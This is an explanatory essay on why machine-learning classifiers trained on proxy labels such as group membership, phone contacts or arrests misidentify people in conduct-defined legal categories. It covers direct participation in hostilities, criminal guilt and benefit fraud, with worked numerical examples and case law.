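# Learned proxy labels for legal and moral categories defined by conduct

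## Categories defined by conduct and the labels a machine can learn

A person belongs to a conduct-defined category because of acts, omissions or a function performed, often only for a limited time. Examples include civilians who take a direct part in hostilities, people who have committed an offence, and claimants who break the conditions of a benefit. The legal tests differ, but all depend on whether the person engaged in the relevant conduct. Armies, police forces and welfare agencies have used machine learning to search large populations for such people, but the software's output usually reflects whether someone resembles or knows people who engaged in that conduct.

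The question of whether a person did something often has the same answer as the question of whether their data resemble those of people who did, so it is easy to swap one for the other without noticing. The answers differ for a man who shares a phone with a fighter, or a claimant whose irregular earnings look like those of someone who cheated. The resulting decision may be an arrest, a stopped payment or, as with the Israeli military's Lavender system, a place on a list of possible targets, and it may affect a person who has done nothing.

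### From records to a flag

A classifier is a rule for guessing something unknown about a person from recorded facts, called features, such as age, address, numbers dialled and past claims. To build the rule, developers collect past examples and attach to each a training label, which is the answer they want the program to reproduce. In their textbook chapter *Classification*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan describe supervised learning as a procedure that takes such pairs of features and labels and returns a rule for new cases.

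The rule usually first produces a risk score, which ranks people by their predicted chance of having the label. The ideal score for each combination of features is the share of people with that combination who have the label. The agency then flags everyone whose score is above a threshold. The right threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If false alarms and misses are equally bad, the best rule is the one with the fewest errors, which flags anyone whose chance of having the label exceeds one half. If false alarms are worse, the threshold should be higher.

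Four measures describe how well the flags fit a category. Accuracy is the share of all people whom the rule sorts correctly. Precision is the share of flagged people who belong to the category, and recall is the share of the category that the rule flags. The false alarm rate is the share of people outside the category whom the rule flags. Accuracy is the best known measure, but it is the least useful for rare events. *Classification* gives the example of a predictor that always forecasts no fatal traffic accident, which will be right about almost everyone but has no value for assessing risk.

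All of these measures need a right answer to compare against, and in practice that answer is the label. The label is often a proxy label, a recorded outcome that developers train a model to predict in place of the category the decision is about. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives several examples. A hospital's model predicts the cost of care instead of medical need, a court's predicts re-arrest instead of reoffending, and an employer's predicts a supervisor's review instead of job performance.

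Much of the research on proxies concerns abstract qualities such as "academic success", which nobody could observe directly even with unlimited access. Conduct is different, at least in part. Somebody either carried the weapons or did not, and a witness could have seen it. The data simply do not contain it, or contain it for very few people. (Where the category also requires intent, as fraud does, some of the difficulty of abstract qualities comes back.)

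Searches for people who did a particular thing often use two kinds of proxy. An association proxy is based on whom a person knows, contacts, lives near or belongs with. A similarity proxy is based on how closely a person's data resemble those of people already labelled, even if they have never met. A similarity model can also include association data, such as the number of calls a person made to suspects, which may be one feature among hundreds.

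Insurers judge people by their similarity to others. In *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a companion chapter from the same textbook, an insurer charges the owner of a bright red sports car more because drivers of such cars have had more accidents. The owner, a highly skilled driver, objects. The chapter gives the legal scholar Frederick Schauer's reply that no insurer can predict anyone's accidents without comparing that person to others. Even a recorder in the car helps only because the insurer can compare its data with other drivers' data. So comparing people cannot in itself be the fault. But an insurer prices a future risk, whereas an official who declares that someone took part in an attack makes a claim about what that person did.

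### A town of 10,000

A label can differ greatly from the category it stands in for, as in an invented town of 10,000 residents, 200 of whom belong to a certain organisation. Sixty members and 10 non-members commit prohibited acts, so the conduct-defined category contains 70 people. The authorities have good membership records for some residents but no usable record of the acts, so their developers train a classifier to predict membership. Suppose it flags all 200 members and nobody else.

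| | Committed the acts | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged (members) | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| Not flagged (outsiders) | 10 | 9,790 | 9,800 |
| Total | 70 | 9,930 | 10,000 |

Measured against its own label, the classifier makes no error at all. Measured against the acts, it does as follows:

- Accuracy: (60 + 9,790) / 10,000 = 98.5%
- Precision: 60 / 200 = 30%
- Recall: 60 / 70 = 86%
- False alarm rate: 140 / 9,930 = 1.4%

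A rule that flags nobody would be right about 9,930 residents, or 99.3%, which is higher than the 98.5% figure. This follows from the one-half threshold described above. If we know only whether a resident is a member, the chance that they committed the acts is 30% for a member and about 0.1% for an outsider, both well below one half.

More data or a better algorithm will not help the developers, because their model already predicts membership without error. The 140 false alarms are members who did not engage in the conduct, and the 10 misses are outsiders who did. Moving the threshold does not help either, because a score that perfectly tracks membership ranks all 200 members together at the top, and no cut-off separates the 60 who engaged in the conduct from the other 140.

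Testing can even lead the developers to choose the wrong model. If a rival classifier flagged exactly the 70 people who committed the acts, a test against membership would show it missing 140 members and wrongly flagging 10 outsiders, for a recall of 30%. A team that picks the model with the best test results would reject it.

Guerdan and colleagues divide the work into two steps. In the measurement step, developers decide what recorded quantity will stand for the thing they care about. In the prediction step, they train a model to predict that quantity. Data held back from training can check only the prediction step, since the thing they care about is not in the data, so good results do not establish that the model predicts the intended target. In *A case study of algorithm-assisted decision making in child maltreatment hotline screening*, Chouldechova, Benavides-Prado and colleagues (2018)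 offer a thought experiment for finding such problems, the Oracle Test, which involves imagining an oracle that predicts the recorded outcome without error and listing the concerns that remain. In the town example, 140 people would still be on the list by mistake even with such an oracle.

Predicting the label better can help, up to a ceiling. Picking residents of the town at random gives a precision of 0.7%, so a classifier that finds members does much better than chance. In some settings, though, a better prediction of the label makes the prediction of conduct worse. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) proves this. Suppose two people have the same arrest record, one of them lives under heavy policing, and where people live has little effect on how much they offend. It takes fewer offences to build up that record under heavy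 policing, so the person from the heavily policed district has probably offended less. That person is also more likely to be arrested again. Adding the district to the model therefore improves its forecast of arrests but worsens its forecast of offending. In the simplest, linear case, the rule is to drop a feature if, with the other features held fixed, it correlates positively with the label and negatively with the true outcome, or the reverse.

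Their evidence for this is stronger for health than for crime. For crime, they used 25,918 real felony cases with real re-arrests but had to simulate the offending, so the results depend on an assumption about neighbourhoods that the exercise cannot test. The health example uses a synthetic copy of patient records that include both cost and later illness. Of two models trained to predict cost, the one with 128 predictors found more high-need patients than the one with 150 at every programme size tested. "Need" here meant having at least three chronic diseases, which is also a proxy, though a much closer one than cost.

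### Three faults that are easy to confuse

People who complain that a system learned from "bad labels" may mean any of three things, and the remedies differ.

Suppose the town did keep a register of who committed the acts, but a clerk entered one record in a hundred wrongly, at random. About 99 innocent residents would be marked as offenders, and one of the 70 offenders would probably be missed. Only about 41% of the people marked as offenders would be offenders. Yet the errors are unrelated to residents' features, so a model trained on enough of these records could still rank residents correctly by how likely they are to have committed the acts. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove a related result that when the label is the truth plus independent noise, adding features does not worsen predictions of the truth and generally improves them.

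Errors in real labels are seldom purely random. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) treats human labelling as a form of measurement, in which each label reflects both the property being labelled and the labeller's habits of thought and circumstances. If the clerk errs more often about one district, the register has label bias, meaning error that varies systematically with people's characteristics, and the ranking becomes less accurate too. Better recording is the remedy for both random and systematic errors.

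A label may describe a different category from the target even when the records are flawless. *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (Tal, 2023) reserves the term "proxy bias" for cases in which the label and the target are different kinds of property, such as the cost of care and the severity of an illness. Membership and conduct are also different kinds of property. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) gives an example from British welfare. The benefits department wanted to find fraud, which requires intent, but its label recorded whether a claim contained an inaccuracy, so honest mistakes were labeled the same way as lies. Checking every inaccuracy twice would have given a more accurate record of inaccuracies but no information about intent.

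Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures the concept it is meant to capture, and the town's classifier lacks it. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) calls this problem "proxy-construct mismatch." To check for one part of it, Coston proposes testing whether a model predicts acceptable outcomes better than it predicts what it must not predict. The town's classifier fails this test, with no errors on membership and 150 on conduct. The remedy is to use a different label or to make no prediction.

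A label can be accurate and still be used for the wrong purpose. Tal retells a case from 1995, when the computer scientist Rich Caruana worked on models to help decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital. The label was death, and the deaths were recorded correctly. A program trained on the data learned that asthma lowers the risk of dying. This was true in those hospitals because doctors often sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care. The rule was sound for predicting who would die under the usual treatment, but using it to decide who could safely go home could have killed people. Tal calls this target specification bias, because doctors wanted to know what would happen if every patient received the same care, which records of actual deaths don't show.

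*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) lists the failure of good predictions to lead to good decisions as a separate problem from the mismatch between target and construct. This failure can arise with a category defined by conduct if people leave the category when they stop the conduct. A correct register of who took part last year is then the wrong basis for action today, and relabelling would not help because the labels are already correct.

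### Leads and findings

Proxies are still valuable as leads. An investigator in the town who has time to interview 200 people will meet one or two offenders by choosing at random and 60 by working through the membership list. But anyone who concluded that all the people on the list committed the acts would be wrong about 140 of them.

Some agencies make this distinction in their own documents. Oregon DHS, the state's human services department, describes a child welfare tool that estimates the chance of a child's removal from home or of a future investigation. The department says that it does not treat the estimate as a definite fact about the future, and that the number should guide decisions by showing how similar cases tended to go. This policy treats the estimate as a lead, but a written policy cannot settle whether staff who are short of time do the same.

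This distinction matters more where a decision carries blame. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* observes that ordinary ideas of culpability almost always rest on some understanding of the actions that caused a harm. Membership and resemblance are not such actions, though they may help an investigator decide where to look for them. Using a proxy as a lead still subjects the 140 members to an inquiry and may let the 10 outsiders escape one. It is defensible only if investigators then look for evidence of the acts themselves, keep the intrusion small and clear anyone against whom they find nothing.

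Alignment researchers study systems that pursue a stated objective instead of the intended one, and a training label is a clear example of a stated objective. When the label stands for conduct, an investigation can sometimes establish afterwards who did what, which makes it possible to count the people the label got wrong. Alignment researchers also worry about Goodhart's law, which *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?* (2022) quotes in its popular form, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". A label that decides whom the state pursues is a target in that sense.

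## What the law asks before someone is targeted, convicted or refused a benefit

How badly a label fits depends on what the legal category requires, which varies between branches of law. A soldier deciding whether to fire, a jury and a benefits officer all need facts about a particular person, but they need different facts, covering different periods, and they resolve doubt differently. Some rules depend on a person's status rather than conduct, and for those a record of affiliation may be the right evidence.

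### Taking a direct part in hostilities

The treaties on armed conflict forbid attacks aimed at civilians, except "for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". The treaties do not define this phrase. The best-known definition comes from *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities* (Melzer, 2009), which sets out the position of the International Committee of the Red Cross after five meetings with legal experts. The guidance does not bind states, and the experts disagreed on several points. Its definition requires a specific act that meets three criteria.

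The first is a threshold of harm. The act must be likely to damage one side's military operations or capacity, or to cause death, injury or destruction to people or objects that the law protects. Because likely harm is enough, a sniper's shot meets the threshold even if it misses. Tapping the enemy high command's telephones also meets it, though it hurts nobody. A villager's refusal to act as an informant does not, whatever the reason for refusing.

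The next requirement is direct causation, which means that the act must bring about the harm in one causal step. Planting and detonating a roadside bomb meets this test, but assembling the bomb in a workshop does not, even though the attack could not happen without it. The experts were divided about bomb-makers. Modern operations involve many people, so an act also counts if it is an integral part of a specific operation that causes the harm directly. One of several lookouts at an ambush takes a direct part. A civilian who drives ammunition to a firing position at the front almost certainly does too, but one who drives it from a factory to a port does not.

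The last criterion, belligerent nexus, requires that the act be designed to support one side in the conflict by harming another. Refugees who block a road as they flee may badly delay an army without taking part in hostilities, but villagers who block the same road to help insurgents withdraw are taking part. Records of people's locations over time would look much the same in both cases.

The relevant purpose is that of the act, and the person's state of mind generally does not matter. Melzer accepts that children, and civilians acting under duress, may lose their protection. He makes an exception for people who have no idea what they are doing, such as a driver unaware that his vehicle carries a remote-controlled bomb.

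Civilians lose protection only while the act lasts. That period includes preparing for the specific attack and travelling there and back, and ends once the person has, for example, hidden the weapon and returned to other activities. Critics call this a "revolving door", because a farmer who fights at night regains protection every morning. Melzer calls it "an integral part, not a malfunction" of the law, since it prevents attacks on people who pose no military threat at the time. He adds that no one can reliably predict what a civilian will do next, even from a record of repeated participation. This claim rests on the experts' discussions, not on data, and a commander who has watched the same man lay several bombs may well doubt it. But the rule does not depend on this claim alone, because even a perfect forecast that the man will attack next week would not show that he is taking part today.

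Attackers must do everything feasible to check whether a person is a civilian and, if so, whether that civilian is taking a direct part in hostilities. If doubt remains, they must presume that the person is protected from attack. They need less certainty than a criminal trial requires, but as much as someone can reasonably reach given the available intelligence, the urgency, and the harm that a mistake in either direction would cause.

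### Belonging to an armed group

In a war between a state and an armed group, the revolving door would give the group's fighters an advantage, because they would regain civilian protection between attacks while the state's soldiers could be attacked at any time. Melzer addresses this with the concept of continuous combat function, under which people whose lasting role involves direct participation, whether they prepare, carry out or command attacks, stop being civilians for as long as they hold that role. The concept reaches somewhat beyond past acts, because a recruit whom the group has trained and equipped to fight may hold the role before their first attack.

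Only some of the people connected with an armed group count as members. Membership, Melzer writes, "cannot depend on abstract affiliation, family ties" or other criteria that invite error and abuse. People become connected with such groups by choice, by force or through their clan, and many of them never fight. Recruiters, trainers, financiers and propagandists may support the group for years and remain civilians unless they also take a direct part in hostilities. The same is true of people who buy, smuggle or maintain weapons outside specific operations. Evidence of a combat function can include a uniform, certain weapons, or repeated attacks in circumstances that suggest a lasting role. A list of a movement's supporters, like the membership records in the town of 10,000, would mix all these people together.

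The US Defense Department's Law of War Manual, first issued in 2015, treats membership of an armed group fighting a state as a status that leaves members open to attack at any time. *Totality of the Circumstances* (2017) explains that this status covers people in support roles, whom the Red Cross test counts as civilians until they commit particular acts.

Since armed groups rarely issue identity cards, the Manual lists indicators of membership. Some are formal, such as a rank, a uniform or a name on a membership list. Others concern behaviour:

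- following the group's orders
- doing work like that of an army's combat or support troops
- using safehouses, training camps or bases closed to outsiders
- travelling along the group's clandestine routes
- travelling with members in remote places or during operations

Maddocks, a former British Army legal officer who teaches at West Point, defends the general approach in *A Living Document* (2024). She points out that a state's logistics and intelligence soldiers are lawful targets even if they never fire a shot. Under the Red Cross test, however, someone who makes bombs for an armed group month after month can remain a civilian, because the work is not tied to a specific operation. She thinks the test fails to account for how much the group's fighting depends on such people and puts state forces at an unfair disadvantage.

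Maddocks worries that the indicators are too broad. Many armed groups govern territory, and people who live there may have little choice but to use the group's guesthouses or roads. The Manual supports several indicators with American court cases about detention at Guantanamo Bay. In one, the judges called a stay at an al-Qaeda guesthouse "overwhelming" evidence of membership. Maddocks objects that the power to detain is often broader than the power to kill, and that the courts in these cases largely deferred to the government. An indicator that worked for al-Qaeda may also fail for a group that runs a town. Under the Manual, a civilian contractor who accompanies a state's army keeps civilian protection, while someone who does similar work for an armed group may count as a member.

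Parity between armies and armed groups is a serious argument about the rule, but it does less to justify the evidence used to identify members. An army's quartermaster has enlisted and wears a uniform, whereas an armed group's quartermaster has to be distinguished from people who cook for the group, house it or live along the roads it uses. The indicators do not separate them well.

Leaving the group raises a similar problem. Under the Manual, former members should show clearly that they have left, perhaps by joining a reconciliation programme or swearing loyalty to the government. Maddocks doubts that people who still live under the group's control can do this safely, and she warns that soldiers might rely on old intelligence.

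*Crowdsourced War* (Hathaway, Pe'er and Vera, 2025) places these positions at two ends of a range. The narrow reading largely follows the Red Cross, and the broad one follows the Manual and the scholarship behind it. They differ on how long a civilian can be targeted as well as on which conduct counts. Under the narrow reading, a civilian who plants a bomb is a lawful target from departure until return. The broad reading can add the planning, the purchase of materials and a period afterwards, which extends the time from hours to weeks and exposes more people to attack. A taxi driver who sometimes carries fighters is a target only on those trips under the narrow reading, but the broad one may make him a target until he visibly breaks with the group. Israel's Supreme Court took a middle course in 2006, treating short rests between attacks in a chain as part of the chain. Even the Manual does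 not treat workers in a munitions factory far from the fighting as direct participants.

How good a proxy is depends on which reading is used. Phone contacts and shared addresses are weak evidence for the three criteria, but they resemble some of the Manual's indicators, so the same data could be a poor proxy under one army's rules and a tolerable one under another's. Neither reading makes association necessary for direct participation. Hathaway and colleagues describe ePPO, a Ukrainian app that lets civilians report a passing missile by pointing a phone at it and pressing a button. The report reaches air defence within seven seconds. They compare the app's users to artillery spotters, a standard example of direct participation, although a user may not know any soldiers.

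The Pentagon last changed its Law of War Manual's rules on doubt in July 2023, in the manual's third update since 2015 (*Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual*, Just Security). It had previously denied that any legal presumption of civilian status existed. Commanders must now presume that a person is protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. *DoD’s law of war about-face is problematic for both civilians and warfighters* (2023) called the change a well-intended mistake that could endanger both groups. The update kept the manual's membership indicators. Hathaway and colleagues, who still cite the July 2023 text in November 2025, note that the section on identifying members does not mention the presumption.

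### Moral liability to defensive harm

Philosophers ask when a person loses the moral right not to be harmed in someone else's defence, a separate question from what the law permits. In *The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing* (2005) and *Killing in War* (2009), Jeff McMahan argues that people lose this right when they are morally responsible for a threat of wrongful harm.

Causing a threat does not by itself make someone liable. In one of McMahan's examples, somebody has secretly rigged a man's phone so that his next call will set off a bomb. The man is not liable, even though his call would kill, because he could not have known. In McMahan's view, a careful driver whose well-kept car swerves towards a pedestrian is liable, because she chose an activity that she knew carried a small risk to others. So liability requires a choice by the person, even if they are not to blame, and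 the driver's cousin is not liable merely for being related to her.

McMahan's account also departs from the law's treatment of soldiers. Invaders may lawfully shoot at a soldier because he belongs to the opposing army, but McMahan holds that membership alone does not make him morally liable to attack. If he only resists an unjust invasion, he poses no wrongful threat and is not liable.

Seth Lazar objects, in *The Responsibility Dilemma for Killing in War* (2010), that no threshold of responsibility for liability to be killed gives acceptable results. If a low level of responsibility is enough, many civilians on the unjust side are liable because they paid taxes or voted for the war. If a high level is required, many of that side's soldiers are not liable, since some are conscripts and some contribute little to the fighting. McMahan replies that civilians usually contribute too little, and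 that killing them too rarely averts a threat, for them to be liable to lethal attack. But this seems true of many soldiers as well. Lazar and McMahan disagree about how much a person must have contributed to be liable, and neither proposes using the person's associations to settle the question.

### Criminal guilt

A crime normally requires an act, or a failure to act where the law imposes a duty, together with a state of mind such as intention, knowledge or recklessness. Some minor offences do not require a mental element. The prosecution must prove every element beyond reasonable doubt, and scholars disagree about whether statistics alone could ever meet that standard. Relations with other people can form part of an offence, as in conspiracy, but the prosecution must still prove that the defendant agreed to the plan.

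In *Scales v. United States* (1961), the US Supreme Court considered when a person can be convicted for belonging to a group. Junius Scales led the Communist Party in North and South Carolina. Prosecutors charged him under the Smith Act, a 1940 statute that made it a crime to belong to a group while knowing that it advocated the violent overthrow of the government. The Court upheld his conviction by five votes to four but read the statute narrowly. The prosecution had to prove that he was an active member, that he knew of the illegal advocacy, and that he specifically intended to bring about the overthrow. Justice Harlan wrote that "guilt is personal", so a link to other people's crimes can justify punishment only if it is substantial enough to make the defendant guilty too.

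Neither side can rely fully on *Scales*. It rules out conviction for nominal membership, but it upheld the conviction and imprisonment of a man who had committed no violence. Justice Douglas objected in dissent that the Court had legalised guilt by association. On the same day, in *Noto v. United States*, the Court reversed another member's conviction because the evidence of the party's illegal advocacy was too weak. A list of who attended party meetings could have helped to prove that Scales was active, but it would have been poor evidence of what he intended.

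In *Robinson v. California* (1962), the Supreme Court held that convicting someone for being an addict, without requiring any act, was cruel and unusual punishment. California had made it an offence to "be addicted to the use of narcotics", and police arrested Lawrence Robinson after seeing needle marks on his arms. The trial judge told the jury that it could convict him for his status alone, and that the offence continued until he reformed. Under such a law, a person could be continuously guilty without ever having used a drug in California. The state could still punish the use, purchase or possession of drugs, and the Court suggested that it could also require addicts to undergo treatment.

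Later decisions have read *Robinson* narrowly, so that it forbids punishment for a status itself but gives little protection to conduct that follows closely from one. In *Powell v. Texas* (1968) the Court upheld an alcoholic's conviction for being drunk in public, and in *City of Grants Pass v. Johnson* (2024) it allowed a city to punish homeless people for camping on public land.

### Entitlement to a benefit

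Benefit rules often depend on facts about a specific period, such as what a claimant earned in a particular fortnight, whether she looked for work that month, or who lived with her at the time. Some of these facts are acts and others are circumstances, but an official needs to know them for the right period.

The basic problem with the income averaging that Australia's welfare agency used was that officials cannot work out what a claimant was owed in a given fortnight from an annual total. Suppose a fortnightly payment of $700 falls by 50 cents for each dollar that a claimant earns above $150 in that fortnight. Two claimants each earn $2,600 over the year. One earns $100 in each of the 26 fortnights and loses nothing. The other earns $1,300 in each of two fortnights and nothing in the other 24, so her payment should fall by $575 twice, or $1,150 in all.

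Entitlement to a benefit seldom depends on blame. In many systems, claimants must repay some overpayments that were not their fault, so owing a debt does not prove that a claimant was dishonest.

The burden of proof varies more in benefit cases than in criminal law. Claimants usually have to supply evidence when they apply, while an agency that wants to recover money usually has to show that it more likely than not overpaid, which is the civil standard. In *Kerr v Department for Social Development* (2004), the House of Lords described British benefit claims as a cooperative process in which each side supplies the information it can best obtain. The US Supreme Court held in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) that an agency must give welfare recipients a hearing before it cuts off their payments, which lets them dispute the facts while they still have money to live on.

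### Where affiliation is the right category

Sometimes the legal test is affiliation. Melzer treats members of a state's regular forces as generally lawful targets, whatever their individual conduct or job. The exceptions are medical and religious staff and those who surrender or are too badly wounded to fight. An accurate army personnel list is therefore good evidence, if it leaves out people who have been discharged.

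Britain's Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offence to belong to a banned organisation, with a defence for people who joined before the ban and have taken no part in the organisation's activities since. Many welfare systems count a partner's income, so whom a claimant lives with can directly affect how much she is owed. In cases like these, developers need to record the correct relationship. A model that predicts contact with soldiers does not identify soldiers, and a shared address does not prove that two people are a couple.

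The table sets the main tests side by side.

| Test | Act or status | Mental state | Time limit | Burden and doubt | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct participation (Melzer) | Specific act meeting all three criteria | Generally irrelevant | The act, its preparation, and travel there and back | Attacker must check; doubt means protection | Commander or soldier |
| Continuous combat function (Melzer) | Lasting role involving direct participation | No separate requirement | While the role lasts | Attacker must check; doubt means protection | Commander or soldier |
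| Armed group membership (US Manual) | Formal or functional membership | Shared hostile intent, inferred from membership | Until the person has clearly left | General presumption of protection; members must show that they have left | Commander or soldier |
| Ordinary crime | Act or omission that the offence defines | Usually intention, knowledge or recklessness | Date or period in the charge | Prosecution, beyond reasonable doubt | Judge or jury |
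| Criminal membership (*Scales*) | Active membership | Knowledge of illegal advocacy and intent to overthrow | Period in the charge | Prosecution, beyond reasonable doubt | Judge or jury |
| Benefit entitlement | Earnings, job search, household and similar facts | Usually none; fraud requires dishonesty | Each payment period | Shared or varies; usually more likely than not | Official, then a tribunal or court |
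| Moral liability (McMahan) | Responsibility for a wrongful threat | Blame unnecessary, but the risk must be foreseeable | While defensive harm could avert the threat | No legal burden | Anyone considering defensive force |

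## How a recorded outcome replaces the category during training

A judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial wants to know whether that person would commit a crime if free. No court has a list of all the crimes that released defendants commit, so developers train risk scores on arrests instead. Courts in several US states have used the best-known of these scores, COMPAS, developed by the American company Northpointe. Northpointe counted someone as a recidivist after a new arrest that was serious enough for fingerprinting and led to a charge.

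To turn the judge's question into a column of ones and zeros, developers must also decide which arrests count, how long to follow each person (often two years) and whose records to use. A person who offends but isn't arrested gets a zero, and so may someone who offends after moving to another state. People who use the resulting score usually call it a risk of reoffending, although it reflects only offences that led to an arrest.

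In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared COMPAS scores with later records from Broward County, Florida. Among defendants with no recorded new offence within two years, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as medium or high risk. Northpointe replied that Black and white defendants with the same score had similar rates of re-arrest. Researchers still disagree about which comparison is the right test of fairness, but both comparisons assume that police records show who reoffended. If the police catch offenders from one group more often than from another, some of the defendants ProPublica counted as wrongly rated did reoffend without being caught, and the two groups may have offended at different rates even where their re-arrest rates were similar.

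### What errors in the label do to the score

Let Y be 1 for a person who belongs to the category and 0 for everyone else. Let L be the recorded label and x the person's features. The label can be 1 for two reasons: the person belongs to the category and the record includes them, or they do not belong and the record includes them by mistake. If b(x) is the rate of missed cases and a(x) the rate of false entries among people with features x, then

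P(L=1|x) = P(Y=1|x)(1 − b(x)) + (1 − P(Y=1|x))a(x)

A well-trained model estimates the left-hand side of the equation, but the judge wants P(Y=1|x). Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016) start from this equation in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* to work out what a model can still learn from faulty labels.

If a and b are the same for everyone, the equation simplifies to a straight line, P(L=1|x) = a + (1 − a − b)P(Y=1|x). The line slopes upwards as long as a + b is below 1, so people with a higher true chance also get a higher score. Suppose the police miss 60% of offenders everywhere and wrongly record 1% of everyone else. Someone with a 50% chance of having offended gets a score of 20.5%, and someone with a 10% chance gets 4.9%. Both scores are too low, but the order is right, and anyone who knew a and b could calculate the true chances. If a + b equals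 1, the line is flat and the label carries no information about the category, and if a + b is above 1, the ranking is reversed.

Label bias means that a or b varies with x. Each kind of person then has a different line, and someone with a higher score may have a lower true chance than someone of another kind with a lower score.

Two hypothetical neighbourhoods, North and South, have 1,000 adults each. In both, 100 adults commit an offence during the year. The police patrol North heavily and arrest 60% of its offenders, but only 20% of South's. They never arrest anyone by mistake. In the last row of the table, South has 150 offenders instead of 100, and everything else stays the same.

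| | Offenders | Share arrested | Arrests | Score per resident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 100 | 60% | 60 | 6% |
| South | 100 | 20% | 20 | 2% |
| South with more offending | 150 | 20% | 30 | 3% |

A model whose only input is where people live rates North's residents as three times as risky as South's, although the two groups offend equally. If South instead has 150 offenders, the model still rates North's residents as twice as risky, which reverses the true order. South would need more than 300 offenders before the model rated its residents as riskier. Yet a + b is below 1 in both places (0.4 in North and 0.8 in South). A model with more features could still rank residents correctly within each neighbourhood, but it would make mistakes when comparing residents of one with residents of the other.

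Some errors that vary between people do not cause this harm. Menon and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the ranking stays the same if errors are most common in borderline cases, as they may be when people label photographs. They also prove that if each person's label is equally likely to be wrong in either direction, and more likely right than wrong, a threshold of one half flags the same people as it would with correct labels. Neither result does much to support using arrests as labels. Errors that follow patrols depend on place rather than on how borderline a case is, and the police miss far more offences than they wrongly record. Even with correct labels, a threshold of one half would flag few people for a rare category.

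### Five sources of bias in the target

The rates a and b describe a mismatch between the label and the truth, but past decisions can also distort the data. In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan and colleagues draw a causal diagram linking the recorded features, the facts only a human decision-maker saw, the decision, the true outcome and the label. They use it to identify five sources of what they call target variable bias.

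Outcome measurement error is the mismatch itself, which can affect any prediction task. The other four arise only where the decision can influence the outcome, as it does with bail. (Classifying an animal in a photograph does not change the animal.)

Intervention effects occur because past decisions changed later outcomes. If a child welfare agency prevented harm by helping a family, the family's record shows no harm, and a model may learn that similar families are safe, much as Caruana's program learned that asthma protects against pneumonia. An agency offering help needs to know what would happen without it, and a judge considering release needs to know what would happen after release. Ordinary records show neither, because they contain the results of whatever officials chose to do. Guerdan and colleagues cite evidence that ignoring intervention effects makes models underestimate risk for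 the high-risk people who would respond best to help.

Selective labels are a problem of missing outcomes. A court can observe whether a released defendant is re-arrested, but not what a jailed one would have done. Selection bias arises when past decisions depended on people's characteristics, so those with recorded outcomes differ from those without. If judges seldom released young men with long records, the data contain few such men, and the ones they did release were probably unusual. Re-arrest models perform worse for groups that judges historically denied bail.

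Confounding occurs when something missing from the data influences both the decision and the outcome. For example, a judge may release a man after hearing that his employer will take him back, and the job may also keep him out of trouble. If the data do not mention the job, an analyst may attribute the job's effect to the release. Standard methods of causal inference cannot fully correct for this.

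These examples are forecasts, and the problem changes when a category depends on past conduct. Auditing a claimant in June cannot change whether she misreported her earnings in March. But only audited claimants have a finding on file, so the labels are still selective, and they are also biased if officials chose whom to audit partly by neighbourhood. If developers label all unaudited claimants as honest, they mislabel those who misreported. The same problem arises when developers train a model on positive cases only.

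Every model that predicts a label in place of the actual target relies on an assumption about how the two are related, even if nobody states it. Five of the methods for combining human and machine judgement that Guerdan and colleagues review assume that the label and the target are identical.

Social scientists check such assumptions by assessing a measure's reliability and construct validity. A measure is reliable if it gives consistent results. Arrest records can be highly reliable, since two clerks reading the same file will usually agree on whether an arrest took place, but still measure offending poorly. Construct validity has several parts. Content validity is the extent to which a measure covers the whole concept, and arrests leave out undetected crime. Discriminant validity is the extent to which it excludes other things, and arrests also reflect police patrols. Predictive validity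 is the extent to which it agrees with related outcomes. Arrests do agree with convictions, but this is weak evidence because nearly every conviction begins with an arrest.

### Re-arrest and reoffending

There is direct evidence that arrest rates vary for reasons other than offending. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite research from Seattle, where concentrating police in certain areas led to higher arrest rates for Black people who delivered drugs than for white people who did the same. Another study they cite measured speeding from mobile phone movements and found that neighbourhoods with similar amounts of speeding had different numbers of tickets.

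Some researchers considered arrests for violent crime a safer label, partly because the police have less discretion over whether to make them. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) found that the likelihood of arrest for a violent crime varies with the characteristics of the offence, including the offender's race. So b varies with x even for violent crime, and restricting the label to such arrests does not remove the problem.

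The theorem that adding a feature can improve a forecast of arrests while worsening one of offending rests on a formula for the size of the damage. Suppose a model already uses some features X, and its developers consider adding another, Z. Adding Z changes the model's mean squared error on the truth by

(reduction in error on the label) − 2 × (average covariance, given X, between the new score and the truth)

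A positive result means that the new model is worse. The first term is never negative, so the better Z predicts the label, the more it must also help predict the truth to be worth including. A feature that changes the scores does harm whenever the covariance is less than half the reduction in error on the label. This is always the case when the covariance is zero or negative, and it can be the case when the covariance is positive. The new model spreads people's scores further apart to fit the label, and this extra spread adds error wherever it does not match differences in the truth.

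To illustrate, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues build a small model of arrests and criminal behaviour in two periods. Past arrests depend on past behaviour and on how heavily the police patrol the neighbourhood, and later arrests depend on later behaviour and the same patrols. They set the strength of each of these links, and of the link between past and later behaviour, at 0.4. If neighbourhood has no effect on behaviour, their equations give these mean squared errors:

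| Information used | Error on later arrests | Error on later behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None (everyone gets the average) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Past arrests | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Past arrests and neighbourhood | 0.84 | 1.14 |

The model that includes neighbourhood predicts arrests best but behaviour worst, less accurately than giving everyone the same score. A larger sample would not help, because these errors remain even with unlimited data. If neighbourhood affects behaviour strongly enough, though, including it improves both predictions.

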